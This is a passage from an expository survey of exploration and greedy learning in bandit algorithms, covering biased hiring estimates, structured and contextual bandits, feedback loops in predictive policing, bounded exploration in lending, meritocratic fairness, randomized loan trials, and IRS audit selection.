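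If each opening attracts one candidate from each group, the mistake doesn't last. The majority candidate sometimes has a very low score, so the minority candidate still scores higher in about one opening in six. The firm hires that person, usually finds more skill than it predicted, and raises its estimate. With ten majority candidates per opening, the minority candidate has to outscore all ten, which would happen only a few times in a million openings. The firm then gets hardly any new data, and its estimate stays at 0.3.

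Komiyama and Noda call it *perpetual underestimation* when no firm hires anyone from a group after the initial hires. With one candidate from each group per opening, they prove that regret (here, the skill that firms lose by not hiring the best candidate) grows no faster than $\sqrt{N}$ over $N$ hires, up to logarithmic factors. With one minority candidate and more than $\log_2 N$ majority candidates, it grows in proportion to $N$, again up to logarithmic factors. The threshold is logarithmic because each added majority candidate halves the chance that all of them are below average. With ten, that happens in one opening out of 1,024, or about once in 1,000 openings. Ten majority candidates are therefore enough for the result to apply to 1,000 hires, and twenty for a million.

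Their simulations gave the same result. In 4,000 runs with two minority candidates per opening, perpetual underestimation was rare with two majority candidates and became more frequent as the number of majority candidates rose to 10, 30 and 100.

Even equal numbers help only if candidates vary enough. The constant in the $\sqrt{N}$ bound grows roughly as $e^{\mu^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $\mu$ is the mean of the characteristics and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. For the test score above, that factor is about 3. If the standard deviation were 1 instead of 2, it would be about 90, because a majority candidate would rarely score low enough for an underestimated rival to be chosen.

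The model is generous to the firms in some ways. They share all their data and measure the skill of everyone they hire correctly. Komiyama and Noda expect slower learning if firms share only some of their records, and a larger gap if minority workers respond to poor prospects by investing less in their skills. (Experiments have also produced stereotypes through repeated choices, both in people and in language models.)

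### Subsidies and interview rules that end

A firm that takes a chance on a minority candidate bears the risk itself, while every later firm can use the result. Komiyama and Noda suggest that a government could pay for this information. Write $\hat q_i$ for a candidate's predicted skill and $\tilde q_i$ for its upper confidence bound, the highest value that is still plausible given the data. The subsidy for hiring that candidate is

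$$s_i = \tilde q_i - \hat q_i.$$

The subsidy acts as an exploration bonus paid in money. A firm that wants the highest sum of predicted skill and subsidy will choose the candidate with the highest $\tilde q_i$, so it follows the UCB rule out of self-interest.

The confidence interval never shrinks to zero, so under this scheme the government would keep paying forever. Komiyama and Noda therefore also analyse a hybrid scheme that pays only while $s_i$ exceeds a set multiple (1 in their simulations) of the standard deviation of predicted skill within the candidate's group. Below that threshold, a candidate who is about one standard deviation better than usual can make up for the group's remaining uncertainty without payment, so ordinary variation among candidates is enough for exploration to continue.

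Their other remedy is the Rooney Rule, under which the National Football League in the United States required teams to interview ethnic-minority candidates for head coaching and other senior jobs. In the model, each firm can interview two people and learns something about their skill that wasn't in the application. Once firms underestimate the minority, both finalists tend to come from the majority. The rule requires one finalist from each group, so a minority finalist can win the job with a good interview despite a low prediction. This works well only if interviews are informative. If they reveal little, the firm will usually still reject the minority finalist because of the low prediction.

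| Policy | Growth of regret over $N$ hires | Total subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| None, one candidate per group | $\sqrt{N}$ | none |
| None, many more majority candidates | $N$ | none |
| UCB subsidy | $\sqrt{N}$ | $\sqrt{N}$ |
| Hybrid subsidy | $\sqrt{N}$ | roughly constant |
| Permanent Rooney Rule | $N$ | none |

All of these rates leave out logarithmic factors.

The Rooney Rule, in the last row, ends underestimation, but its regret still grows because it can keep one of the strongest candidates off the shortlist. With ten majority candidates and one minority candidate of equal ability on average, the two strongest are both from the majority in 82 percent of openings. The rule then forces the firm to drop one of them from the shortlist, even long after firms have learned the correct weights. In simulations of 1,000 hires, the permanent rule led to more regret than no policy. Komiyama and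 Noda got less regret and fairer hiring when they applied the rule to only the first 100 hires.

They prefer temporary measures mainly because a shortage of data holds the minority back, and once firms have the data, the measure has only drawbacks. They add that temporary policies are politically easier to introduce and cheaper to run. But they also cite a laboratory experiment in which the benefits of affirmative action faded when it ended before people's beliefs had changed. The hybrid scheme avoids this by ending the subsidy when there is enough data instead of on a set date.

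The case for withdrawing the subsidy depends on the groups being identical and on firms measuring skill correctly. If managers' ratings are biased, the subsidy will still end on schedule, and the bias will remain.

### When the current best option gives itself away

Hiring is one example of a general question that *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) answers for a very broad class of problems. In a structured bandit, the learner knows something about how the options' rewards are related, so trying one option can give information about another. Formally, the learner has a list of possible reward functions, each giving an average reward for every option, and knows that one of them is true. A greedy learner finds the function that best fits its data and picks the option with the highest average reward under that function.

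Their condition for success is *self-identifiability*. A problem is self-identifiable if, for every option that isn't the best, knowing its exact average reward and the problem's structure would be enough to conclude that some other option is better. Greedy learning then succeeds from any starting data, and its regret grows only logarithmically. If the condition fails, at least one reward function on the list is a "decoy", which gives some inferior option its true reward but wrongly makes that option the best. A greedy learner can settle on that option and never see anything that contradicts the decoy.

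Suppose option A succeeds 40 percent of the time and option B 60 percent, and the learner knows that the two rates add up to 100 percent. It tries each once, and by bad luck A succeeds and B fails, so it continues with A. Because the rates are linked, each trial of A also gives it information about B. After ten trials of A with four successes, the rates that best fit all the data are about 45 percent for A and 55 percent for B, so the learner switches to B.

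Without the known total, the learner would never try B again after this start, because A's average can't fall back to zero. This start has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, and after it the learner would get an average of 20 fewer successes in every 100 trials. The decoy here could be a world in which A succeeds 40 percent of the time and B only 30 percent. Trials of A look the same in that world as in the real one.

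More starting data would lower the risk but not remove it. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) summarises earlier proofs that, when options are unrelated, greedy learning still fails with substantial probability even if it starts with many samples. It also fails when the decision-makers are modestly optimistic or pessimistic, or when they start from a prior belief and update it correctly.

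Slivkins and colleagues show that richer structure usually doesn't keep greedy learning from getting stuck when there are no contexts, meaning that the learner faces the same situation every round. They examine three kinds of problems: those in which rewards are a weighted sum of an option's features, those in which similar options have similar rewards, and those in which reward is a polynomial function of a single number, such as a price. Decoys exist for almost every instance of all three. Greedy learning succeeds only where almost any sensible method would, because in those instances knowing an inferior option's reward is enough to tell that it is inferior.

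These results are about the very long run. "Failure" means that, with some starting data, the learner has a positive probability of getting stuck, and the minimum probability that Slivkins and colleagues can guarantee is often tiny. A designer can't use the theorem to estimate the size of the risk in a particular system.

### How contexts change the picture

If the cases vary from round to round, a greedy learner may make different choices and so collect more varied data. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features. The learner has often picked options with features (1, 0), which earn 0.3 on average, and options with features (1, 1), which earn 0.5. The weights must then be 0.3 and 0.2, so the learner can work out that an untried option with features (1, 2) would earn 0.7. Slivkins and colleagues prove that greedy learning succeeds in this kind of problem if each option's features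 vary, even slightly, in every direction and independently of the other options.

Greedy learning can still fail if one feature appears in only one option. Suppose a clinic has several drugs made from familiar compounds and one drug made from a compound the others lack. If the first estimate for the new compound is very low, greedy learning will avoid that drug. The clinic will learn the weights of the familiar compounds precisely from the other drugs, but it won't learn whether the new one helps or harms. Slivkins and colleagues construct a decoy this way, by reversing the sign of the weight on a feature that only one option has.

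They also find that contexts help much less if the learner knows only that similar cases and options have similar rewards. Decoys then exist for almost every instance, because evidence from one region is little help in predicting rewards in distant ones. To succeed, greedy learning seems to need both varied cases and a formula that lets the learner apply what it finds in some cases to others, and the formula has to be right.

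### The case against deliberate exploration

Exploration has a cost that falls on particular people. A doctor who gives a patient the treatment that currently looks worse may help future patients, but not this one. Partly for that reason, Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, asked when a learner can do without it. They study a choice between two treatments, each with its own weights. Write $X$ for a patient's features. Their condition, *covariate diversity*, is that there is some $\lambda_0 > 0$ such that for every direction $u$,

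$$\lambda_{\min}\!\left( \mathbb{E}\left[ X X^\top \mathbf{1}\{X \cdot u \ge 0\} \right] \right) \ge \lambda_0 .$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{X \cdot u \ge 0\}$ keeps only the patients on one side of a dividing line. The matrix measures how widely their features are spread in each direction, and its smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}$, is the spread in the direction where they vary least. So the condition requires that, for every line through the origin, the patients on either side still vary in every direction.

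A greedy learner draws such a line by giving treatment 1 to patients for whom $X \cdot (\hat\beta_1 - \hat\beta_2)$ is positive, where $\hat\beta_1$ and $\hat\beta_2$ are the estimated weights, and treatment 2 to the others. If the condition holds, both treatments keep receiving a steady share of varied patients however wrong the current estimates are, and the estimates converge to the true weights. Under some further standard assumptions, Bastani and colleagues prove that regret then grows only as $\log T$ over $T$ patients, which is the slowest rate any algorithm can achieve.

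Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit*, get a similar result from much less variety. In their model, an adversary chooses every option's features to make learning as hard as possible, but each feature then receives a little random noise. If a single set of weights applies to all options, greedy learning needs no starting data, and its regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. The bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the noise.

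If each option has its own weights, greedy learning needs a "warm start", a batch of initial cases for every option. The batch doesn't have to grow with $T$, but it must be larger when the noise is small or the true weights are close to zero. Kannan and colleagues prove that without a large enough batch, there are simple problems in which greedy learning has a constant probability of losing reward in every round. Komiyama and Noda's firms have this problem because they estimate separate weights for each group. A single set of weights would let them learn about minority candidates from majority hires, but it would misjudge minority candidates if the true weights differed between the groups.

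Experiments also support greedy learning. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by Bietti and others on 524 public datasets, in which the greedy method had lower regret than a wide range of methods that explore on more than 400 of the datasets. The greedy method also does well on revenue in tax audits. Exploration is therefore a poor default when cases are plentiful and varied and mistakes are serious.

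### Why a rare yes/no feature is different

Bastani and colleagues note that covariate diversity rules out models with a constant term, which most applied regressions include. A constant is a feature that equals 1 for everyone, so if a direction $u$ puts a weight of −1 on it and 0 on all other features, nobody has $X \cdot u \ge 0$. A yes/no feature causes a similar problem. Let $z$ be 1 for patients who carry a certain gene variant and 0 for everyone else, and let $u$ put a weight of −1 on $z$ and 0 on all other features. Then $X \cdot u = -z$, which is at least zero only for non-carriers. They all have $z = 0$, so the smallest eigenvalue is zero and the condition fails.

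Suppose treatment A helps half of all patients, while treatment B helps half of the non-carriers and 70 percent of the carriers. The clinic has tried B on three carriers and it failed each time, which has a probability of 2.7 percent. If carriers have a separate term in the model, a greedy clinic will now give A to every carrier. Non-carriers may go on receiving both treatments, depending on their age and other features, and the clinic will learn a lot about B from them, but nothing that helps it estimate the carrier term.

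Changing the numbers used to code yes and no can formally satisfy the condition. Bastani and colleagues' examples include yes/no features coded as +1 and −1, with both values equally common and no constant term. But for a feature that 1 percent of patients have, coded as the difference from its average, $\lambda_0$ is at most about 0.0001. Their regret bound contains a factor of $1/\lambda_0^2$, which would then be at least 100 million, making the guarantee too weak to be of practical use.

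The random noise in Kannan and colleagues' model doesn't fit such features either. It shifts values slightly, which makes sense for a blood-pressure reading but not for a gene variant, which a patient either carries or doesn't.

An error about carriers would also have little effect on overall results. If carriers make up 1 percent of patients and the error lowers each one's chance of recovery by 20 percentage points, the clinic loses two recoveries per 1,000 patients. A greedy method could still have the lowest regret in a comparison because it avoids losses from exploration on the other 99 percent. Good average performance is therefore weak evidence that the method has learned about rare cases.

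*Greedy-First*, an algorithm by Bastani and colleagues, is designed to explore only when it has to. It starts out greedy and tracks the smallest eigenvalue for each option, which measures how varied that option's data are. If any of these eigenvalues grows too slowly, it switches to a method that explores. Its regret grows as $\log T$ even without the diversity condition, and it beat standard exploring algorithms in their simulations. It also starts exploring when one option is bad for everybody, because a greedy learner stops collecting data on that option too. A person could then decide to drop the option instead of testing it further.

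Such checks are necessary because the theory assumes that cases are diverse enough, which *RIE-Greedy* (2026) notes is difficult to verify in practice. The paper adds that this passive kind of exploration may fail when conditions change. For example, a treatment could improve after the learner has rightly stopped using it, and the learner would have no data showing the improvement.

Variety can come from the decision rule as well as from the cases. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) analyses learners that are penalised for departing from a reference policy that chooses partly at random. With a strong penalty, the learner's choices stay random enough that it needs no exploration bonus. As the penalty weakens, the choices concentrate more on the option that currently looks best, and deliberate exploration again gives the better guarantee.

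### When another group's data make things worse

Exploration can also shift its burden from one group to another. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a navigation service that directs drivers over one of two bridges. The majority, 95 percent of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Of the minority, 95 percent can reach only the bottom bridge, and the remaining 5 percent can use either. The service can choose a bridge only for this last group, one in 400 of all drivers.

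Suppose the service uses a UCB rule. Majority drivers give it a lot of data on the top bridge, so the bottom bridge has the larger exploration bonus, and the service tends to send drivers who can use either bridge over the bottom one. If the service had only minority drivers, most of its data would be about the bottom bridge, and it would send them over the top one instead. The majority's presence therefore makes the minority worse off when the top bridge is slightly better. Raghavan and colleagues prove that the minority's regret stays constant if the service runs on the minority alone but grows as $\sqrt{T}$ if it runs on everyone. When the bottom bridge is better, the minority benefits from the majority's presence.

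No algorithm can get the better outcome every time, because the difference between the bridges in this example is $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is too small to detect reliably within $T$ trips. If each bridge is equally likely to be the better one, every algorithm's expected minority regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$.

The potential harm in the example is tiny. If the reward is an on-time arrival, the bridges' on-time rates differ by a tenth of a percentage point. About 2,500 drivers in a million trips have a choice, so the worst possible result is two or three extra late arrivals. The example shows that more data can hurt a group, but the proof doesn't address how much it does so in real services.

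Greedy learning removes this harm if the data are diverse enough. Raghavan and colleagues assume that the same weights apply to both groups and that new data reach the learner in batches. Like Kannan and colleagues, they also add random noise to the features of every option. The minority's regret under greedy learning is then close to the lowest that any algorithm could achieve, whether it ran on the minority alone or on everyone. (The researchers average regret over a prior distribution for the weights, and "close" again means up to logarithmic factors.) With this noise, every trip carries information about all the weights, so the service doesn't have to use minority drivers to fill gaps in its knowledge. The bridge example lacks this noise, since a route either crosses a particular bridge or doesn't.

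### Patrols that follow their own discoveries

A feedback loop can arise even when the system keeps trying every option, if it ignores how often it has tried each one. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents patrol decisions by an urn with balls of two colours, one for each neighbourhood. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol that neighbourhood and put the ball back, adding another of the same colour if they discover a crime. Suppose a patrol discovers a crime 20 percent of the time in one neighbourhood and 10 percent in the other, and the urn starts with ten balls of each colour. After about 6,000 patrols, it would typically hold around 1,000 balls for the first neighbourhood and 100 for the second. Over 90 percent of patrols would then go to a place with only twice as much crime, and the share would keep rising towards 100 percent.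 If the two rates were equal, early luck would determine the split. Crimes that residents report can dampen the loop but not remove it, because discoveries still depend on where the patrols go. The paper corrects the loop by making a discovery less likely to add a ball the more often patrols visit that neighbourhood, which has the same purpose as propensity weighting. In the example, the first neighbourhood's share of patrols would then settle near two-thirds, matching its share of the crime.

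## Lending to applicants the old model would refuse

Police can patrol either of two neighbourhoods at much the same cost, but a lender that tries out applicants its old model would refuse risks losing money, because a default usually costs more than a repaid loan earns. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical bank that breaks even if borrowers repay 70 percent of its loans. The bank earns 0.3 units on each repaid loan and loses 0.7 on each default. If it made 100 trial loans and half the borrowers repaid, it would lose 20 units.

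It would also leave 50 people in default. One large South African lender reported defaulters to credit bureaus and pursued them with phone calls, court summonses and wage deductions (Karlan and Zinman, 2008, *Expanding Credit Access*). A lender that explores therefore has to decide how far below its usual standard it will go. *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2021) proposes a method that sometimes approves applicants somewhat below the cutoff, but never those far below it.

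### What approved loans leave out

*Causal Inference in Credit Scoring*, an online textbook chapter, simulates a lender that approves 40 percent of applicants. Of those, 3.9 percent default, but the rate would be 19.0 percent if the lender approved everyone. These figures imply that 29 percent of the refused applicants would default, so a lender that judged them by its existing borrowers would greatly underestimate their risk. The other 71 percent would repay, but the lender has no record of which ones.

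Selective labels can also make a lender too strict. Suppose the people who would repay have credit scores that average 680, and those who would default have scores that average 560. The groups are equally large, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50. The cutoff with the fewest mistakes is then 620, halfway between the averages. A lender with a cutoff of 630 sees only the upper part of each curve, where good borrowers average 694 and defaulters 653. If it took these for the averages of all applicants, it would raise its cutoff to about 674 and refuse 45 percent of the people who would repay, compared with 12 percent at the best cutoff. The next round of loans would raise the cutoff again.

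A lender can avoid this mistake by modelling the chance of repayment at each score, but it has to extrapolate below the cutoff. Kilbertus and colleagues simulated this with data on FICO scores, the most widely used credit scores in the United States. The simulated bank drew 10,000 applicants, approved those above a starting cutoff, fitted a logistic regression to their repayments and then approved everyone whose predicted chance of repayment exceeded 70 percent. With starting cutoffs of 650 or more, the resulting rules were practically worthless to the bank. Most people with high scores repay, so the fitted curve was probably too flat and predicted repayment for nearly everyone. That would also explain why these rules approved white and Black applicants at similar rates.

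Refitting the model may not help. Some learning methods change a rule only when it makes errors on the training data. If everyone above an overly strict cutoff repays, there are no errors, and such a method leaves the cutoff where it is. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a lender that starts with too strict a cutoff can't reach the best one if its updates never lead it to approve anyone it would previously have refused.

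### Bounded exploration step by step

The method of Yang and colleagues starts with estimates of two score distributions, one for applicants who would repay and one for those who would default. It sets the cutoff $\theta$ to minimise the expected number of wrong decisions, counting both refusals of good borrowers and approvals of bad ones. It then calculates a lower limit, $LB$, from the estimated distribution of defaulters:

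$$\hat F_0(\hat\omega_0) - \hat F_0(LB) = \hat F_0(\theta) - \hat F_0(\hat\omega_0).$$

$\hat F_0(x)$ is the estimated share of defaulters with scores below $x$, and $\hat\omega_0$ is a reference point in their distribution, such as the median. The formula sets the limit so that, if the estimate is right, half of the defaulters with scores between $LB$ and $\theta$ are below the reference point and half are above it.

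The lender approves everyone above the cutoff, approves applicants between the limit and the cutoff with probability $\varepsilon$, and refuses everyone below the limit. Once it knows the outcomes of enough loans, it checks whether the defaulters in the trial range split evenly around the reference point. If they don't, it moves the reference point to their median. It updates the distribution of good borrowers in a similar way. Because it approves everyone above the cutoff but only some people below it, its raw data contain too many high scores. It therefore uses only a random share $\varepsilon$ of the loans above the cutoff in these updates, which serves the same purpose as propensity weighting.

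Suppose the lender in the example knows that good borrowers average 680 but wrongly believes that defaulters average 580. Its cutoff is 630 and its limit 530. In the first batch, about 59 percent of the defaulters in the trial range have scores below 580, so the lender lowers its estimate. With large batches, the figures develop like this:

| Batch | Estimated average of defaulters | Cutoff | Lower limit |
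|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 580 | 630 | 530 |
| 2 | 572 | 626 | 518 |
| 3 | 567 | 623 | 510 |
| 4 | 564 | 622 | 505 |
| Eventually | 560 | 620 | 500 |

The trial range doesn't shrink as the lender learns. In this example it widens from 100 points to 120, because the limit depends on the estimated distribution and not on how uncertain the estimate is. Exploration declines only if the lender reduces $\varepsilon$. The lender can do this on a fixed schedule or in proportion to the gap between the errors it observes and the errors its estimates predict.

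The lender can narrow the range by choosing a higher reference point. Using the 60th percentile instead of the median would raise the first limit from 530 to 562. Suppose 1,000 people apply and $\varepsilon$ is 10 percent. Without a limit, about 46 trial loans would end in default. A limit of 530 reduces that to 32, and a limit of 562 to 20. The number repaid stays at seven or eight, because hardly any good borrowers have very low scores. Even with the higher limit, almost three-quarters of the people in the trial would default.

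### Convergence and simulations

Yang and colleagues prove that their estimates converge to the true values. They also prove that a lender that never explores ends up overestimating the scores of both good and bad borrowers, and that exploration without a lower limit removes the bias. The proof for bounded exploration assumes that each distribution has a single peak, that $\varepsilon$ never reaches zero, and that the cutoff stays between the reference points of the two distributions.

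The most restrictive assumption is that the lender already knows the shape of each distribution and has only one number to learn about it, such as its average. A lender with that much knowledge could correct for its cutoff statistically, without making any risky loans. The lender in the example went wrong because it treated the average above 630 as the average for everyone. Exploration is more valuable when the shape is unknown, but then data from above the limit can't show what happens below it. (Yang and colleagues also describe a version for bell curves with unknown averages and spreads.)

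In simulations with bell curves, exploration without a limit corrected the estimates faster than bounded exploration, because it also collected low scores, and it made fewer wrong decisions overall. Bounded exploration did better only when mistakes counted exponentially more the further the applicant was from the cutoff. The case for a lower limit therefore depends on how much worse it is to lend to someone far below the cutoff than to someone just below it, which a lender would have to measure from its own losses.

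The researchers also tested the method on the Adult dataset, which contains 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, which stands in for repaying a loan. They used 2.5 percent of the data for a deliberately biased starting estimate and fed in the rest as if people were applying one after another. The estimates improved for white and non-white people, as did the accuracy of the decisions and their fairness, measured by whether qualified people in both groups had the same chance of approval. But the method was slowest for non-white people with high incomes, a group that a lender might most want to learn about. There were only 1,080 of them, and the estimate for them was still wrong when the data ran out. It became accurate only after the researchers generated artificial cases.

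Exploration was also very frequent in this test. The schedule lowered $\varepsilon$ by 0.1 after every 10,000 people. If $\varepsilon$ started at 1, as in the published algorithm, it was still 0.6 when the data ran out. Few lenders would approve 60 percent of the applicants just below their cutoff. The method also corrected the estimates on two larger datasets, 174,048 FICO records and a newer census-based dataset of about 1.66 million people. All these datasets include everyone's outcome, so the tests show that the method can recover known answers, but they don't show how much it would cost a lender.

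Fairness rules can slow learning. If a rule lowers one group's cutoff from 630 to 620 while the reference point stays at 580, the limit rises from 530 to 540 and the trial range shrinks from 100 points to 80. More people in that group get loans immediately, but the lender takes longer to correct its estimates for the group.

### Small loans as trials

A lender can also reduce the cost of a trial by lending less. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025) call this an intermediate action in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, and give the examples of a microloan before a full loan and an internship before a permanent job. A default on a small loan shows that the borrower is a bad risk, but repayment is weaker evidence, because someone who can pay back $100 may still default on $5,000. Suppose 40 of 100 trial borrowers would default on a full loan, and half of those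 40 repay a small one. The lender would see 80 repayments, but only 60 of those borrowers would repay a full loan.

Yang and colleagues compare the options in a model with two stages. The lender can explore with full or small loans in the first stage, and then uses what it has learned, without exploring, in the second. They prove that full loans bring the second cutoff closer to the best one on average, if scores follow bell curves of equal width. Small loans can still cost less overall. Write $D$ for the loss from a default on a full loan, $d$ for the loss from a default on a small one and $M$ for the loss from refusing a good customer. Let $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ be the shares of bad and good borrowers, and $N_1$ and $N_2$ the numbers of applicants in the two stages. If $\gamma$ is the chance that a bad borrower repays a small loan, small loans are the cheaper choice when

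$$\left(1 - \frac{N_2}{N_1}\right)(D\alpha_0 - M\alpha_1) \;\ge\; d(1-\gamma)\alpha_0 .$$

If bad loans are the larger concern ($D\alpha_0$ exceeds $M\alpha_1$), this can hold only if fewer people apply in the second stage than in the first. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the result for a growing lender, which has the most to gain from learning. In simulations with 500 applicants in each stage, small loans were still cheaper. But a model with only one later stage favours small loans, because the lender has little time to benefit from better estimates.

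As Yang and colleagues define $\gamma$, a high value means that more bad borrowers repay the small loan and look like good ones, so small loans identify bad borrowers less accurately. Yet they interpret a high value as a sign of accurate identification. A high $\gamma$ makes the condition easier to meet because the trials cost less, even though the lender learns less from them.

### Giving every applicant some chance

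Kilbertus and colleagues argue against any lower limit. Their rules give every kind of applicant some chance of approval, so the lender can use propensity weighting to estimate how profitable any other rule would have been, without knowing the shape of the score distributions. Under bounded exploration, the lender can't do this for rules that approve people below the limit.

Full randomisation would also work, but Kilbertus and colleagues consider it unacceptable, since in the courts it would mean releasing defendants by coin flip. They suggest a "semi-logistic" rule instead. It approves everyone whose model score $s$ is zero or higher, and approves the others with probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. An applicant at −1 has a 27 percent chance of approval and one at −5 has a 0.7 percent chance, so very risky applicants rarely get loans. But a loan at −5 has a weight of about 150, so a single default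 could change the estimates considerably.

Kilbertus and colleagues tested their rules on records of offenders in Broward County, Florida, where the decision was whether to release someone and the outcome was whether police rearrested them within two years. A rule with a fixed cutoff did slightly better at first. After about 100 of the 200 rounds, the exploring rules were ahead, even counting all the losses made while learning, and their release rates differed less between white and other offenders. The researchers treated these records as the whole population, but they acknowledge that the records are probably affected by selective labels themselves. The result is therefore evidence that the gains from exploration can outweigh the losses, but not that they would in a real court or bank.

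### Never favouring a worse applicant

Exploration can give one person a loan for the sake of information while a better applicant goes without. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, turn this objection into a rule. A learner is fair if, with high probability, it never gives one applicant a higher chance of selection than another unless the first really is better, meaning that their expected reward is higher. In symbols, for applicants $i$ and $j$ with selection probabilities $\pi$ and true expected rewards $f$, in every round,

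$$\pi_i > \pi_j \quad \text{only if} \quad f_i > f_j .$$

UCB can easily break this rule, because its bonus can put a poor option with little data ahead of a better one. Greedy learning can break it too, since it may act on a wrong estimate, so the rule isn't a reason to go back to greedy learning. Bounded exploration satisfies the rule within a group if a higher score always means a better chance of repayment, because the chance of approval never falls as the score rises. It may break the rule between groups, because Yang and colleagues estimate a separate cutoff for each group, and an error in one can deny a loan to someone who is as good a risk as an approved applicant from another group. Their fairness constraints apply to the cutoffs, not to the trial loans.

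The best policy satisfies the rule automatically, but a learner hasn't found that policy yet. Joseph and colleagues' algorithm, FairBandits, gives two options equal chances while their confidence intervals overlap. Suppose a lender sorts applicants into three categories, with plausible repayment rates of 60–75, 70–85 and 80–95 percent. The lender can already tell that the third category is better than the first. But the second category's range overlaps with both of the others, so it must have the same chance as each of them, which makes all three chances equal.

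Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret over $T$ rounds with $k$ categories is of order $\sqrt{k^3T}$ for FairBandits and $\sqrt{kT}$ for ordinary methods. An ordinary learner does noticeably better than arbitrary choices after about $k$ rounds, while a fair one may need about $k^3$. With 10 categories, that is 1,000 rounds instead of 10. Joseph and colleagues prove that no fair algorithm can avoid this delay in the worst case. In their worst case, neighbouring categories differ by only about $1/(3k)$, so telling two of them apart takes on the order of $k^2$ observations of each. When all categories have equal chances, each is chosen about once every $k$ rounds, so collecting those observations takes on the order of $k^3$ rounds.

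How long the lender takes to learn who will repay depends on how repayment relates to applicants' features. If repayment is a weighted sum of the features, the learning time grows only polynomially with the number of features. If people repay only when they meet every condition on an unknown list, such as having a degree and no previous default, it can grow exponentially. Twenty yes/no features, for example, have about a million combinations.

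Researchers have responded by changing what the learner may do or how it measures fairness. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016) keeps the strict rule but lets a company choose several people from a large pool, or everyone who qualifies. That suits lending, where one approval needn't prevent another. *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2022) compares candidates by their rank within their own group. Since its learner can't be fair in every round, it tries to minimise the total unfairness over time, without an initial period of pure exploration.

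The strict rule can also harm the applicants it is meant to protect. Until the lender is certain that one category is worse, it must give applicants in that category as many chances as the others, and many of them may default. A lower limit would spare them, but the rule doesn't let the lender set one on suspicion alone.

### Lenders that approved applicants at random

Real lenders have run similar trials, mainly to find out how credit affects borrowers. For *Microcredit in Theory and Practice*, Karlan and Zinman (2011) worked with First Macro Bank near Manila, which scored applicants from 0 to 100, refused those below 31 and approved those above 59. A computer approved applicants in between at random, with a 60 percent chance for scores up to 45 and 85 percent for higher scores. This is very close to bounded exploration with fixed limits. Of 1,601 applicants in the random range, the computer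 approved 1,272, although 351 of them never received a loan. Borrowers were late at some point on a third of the loans, and the bank wrote off 7.4 percent.

The South African lender also set a lower limit, but relied on its staff's judgment to apply it. Loan officers sorted rejected applicants into hopeless and marginal cases, and a computer randomly selected some of the marginal ones for approval. The officers approved only 53 percent of those selected, partly because their pay gave them an incentive to avoid risk. The additional loans, at an annual interest rate of 200 percent, appear to have been profitable, though much less so than the lender's usual ones. This is the best evidence here that exploration can reveal profitable customers whom a lender would normally refuse. It doesn't show that the lender's later decisions improved, because another company took over the lender before the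 results could be used.

In a trial in Nigeria, a phone-based lender approved a random half of its applicants whatever their credit score, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation. The risk was small because first loans were capped at random amounts between about $3 and $36, much like the small loans in Yang and colleagues' model.

No lender appears to have published a comparison of bounded exploration with its existing approval rule. Karlan and Zinman note that random approvals help a lender refine its scoring model, but their two studies are mainly about what happened to the applicants.

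Those effects varied. In South Africa, applicants selected for approval were more likely to keep their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to go hungry 6 to 12 months later, but they also reported more stress and depression. Near Manila, applicants selected for approval coped better with risk, but their households' businesses had about 0.27 fewer paid employees, against an average of 0.88, and their well-being was slightly lower. In Nigeria, *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) found that automatic approval substantially improved well-being after about three months. All these results are averages over everyone selected for approval. People who repaid may have gained while those who defaulted ended up worse off. A lender that counts only its own losses would not detect that difference.

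## Choosing tax returns to audit

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits returns to recover unpaid tax, but it must also estimate the "tax gap", the amount of tax that goes unpaid across the whole population. It therefore needs accurate estimates even for people it has little reason to audit, whereas a lender needs them only for people it might lend to. The IRS's latest estimate of the tax gap is $688 billion for 2021, including $542 billion from underreporting, according to *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA).

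The IRS has traditionally run separate audits to collect unpaid tax and to estimate the tax gap. Operational audits target returns that look wrong. The National Research Program selects about 15,000 returns a year at random, within groups defined mainly by income and tax credits, and its examiners check each one almost line by line. The IRS uses these random audits to estimate the tax gap and to train the model that helps pick targets for operational audits. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether a single set of audits could do both. A small amount of random exploration made the estimate for the whole population much more accurate, but the rule that never explored raised the most money.

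### Nine years of audits, replayed

Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as if they were the whole population. Examiners had checked all of these returns, so the researchers knew what any selection would have found. They tested every selection rule on the same 20 random subsets, each containing 80 percent of the returns. The rule chose 600 returns per year from each subset.

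Results arrived a year late, as they tend to with real audits, so a rule choosing returns in 2008 had results only from 2006. Every rule chose at random in the first two years, giving each 1,200 random audits. The reward was the extra tax that examiners found. The researchers counted negative amounts as zero and capped the largest 1 percent.

They predicted this amount from about 500 entries on each return, using a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a different random part of the data. Each rule also had to estimate the average unreported tax per return every year. Most rules did this by averaging the forest's predictions for the whole population.

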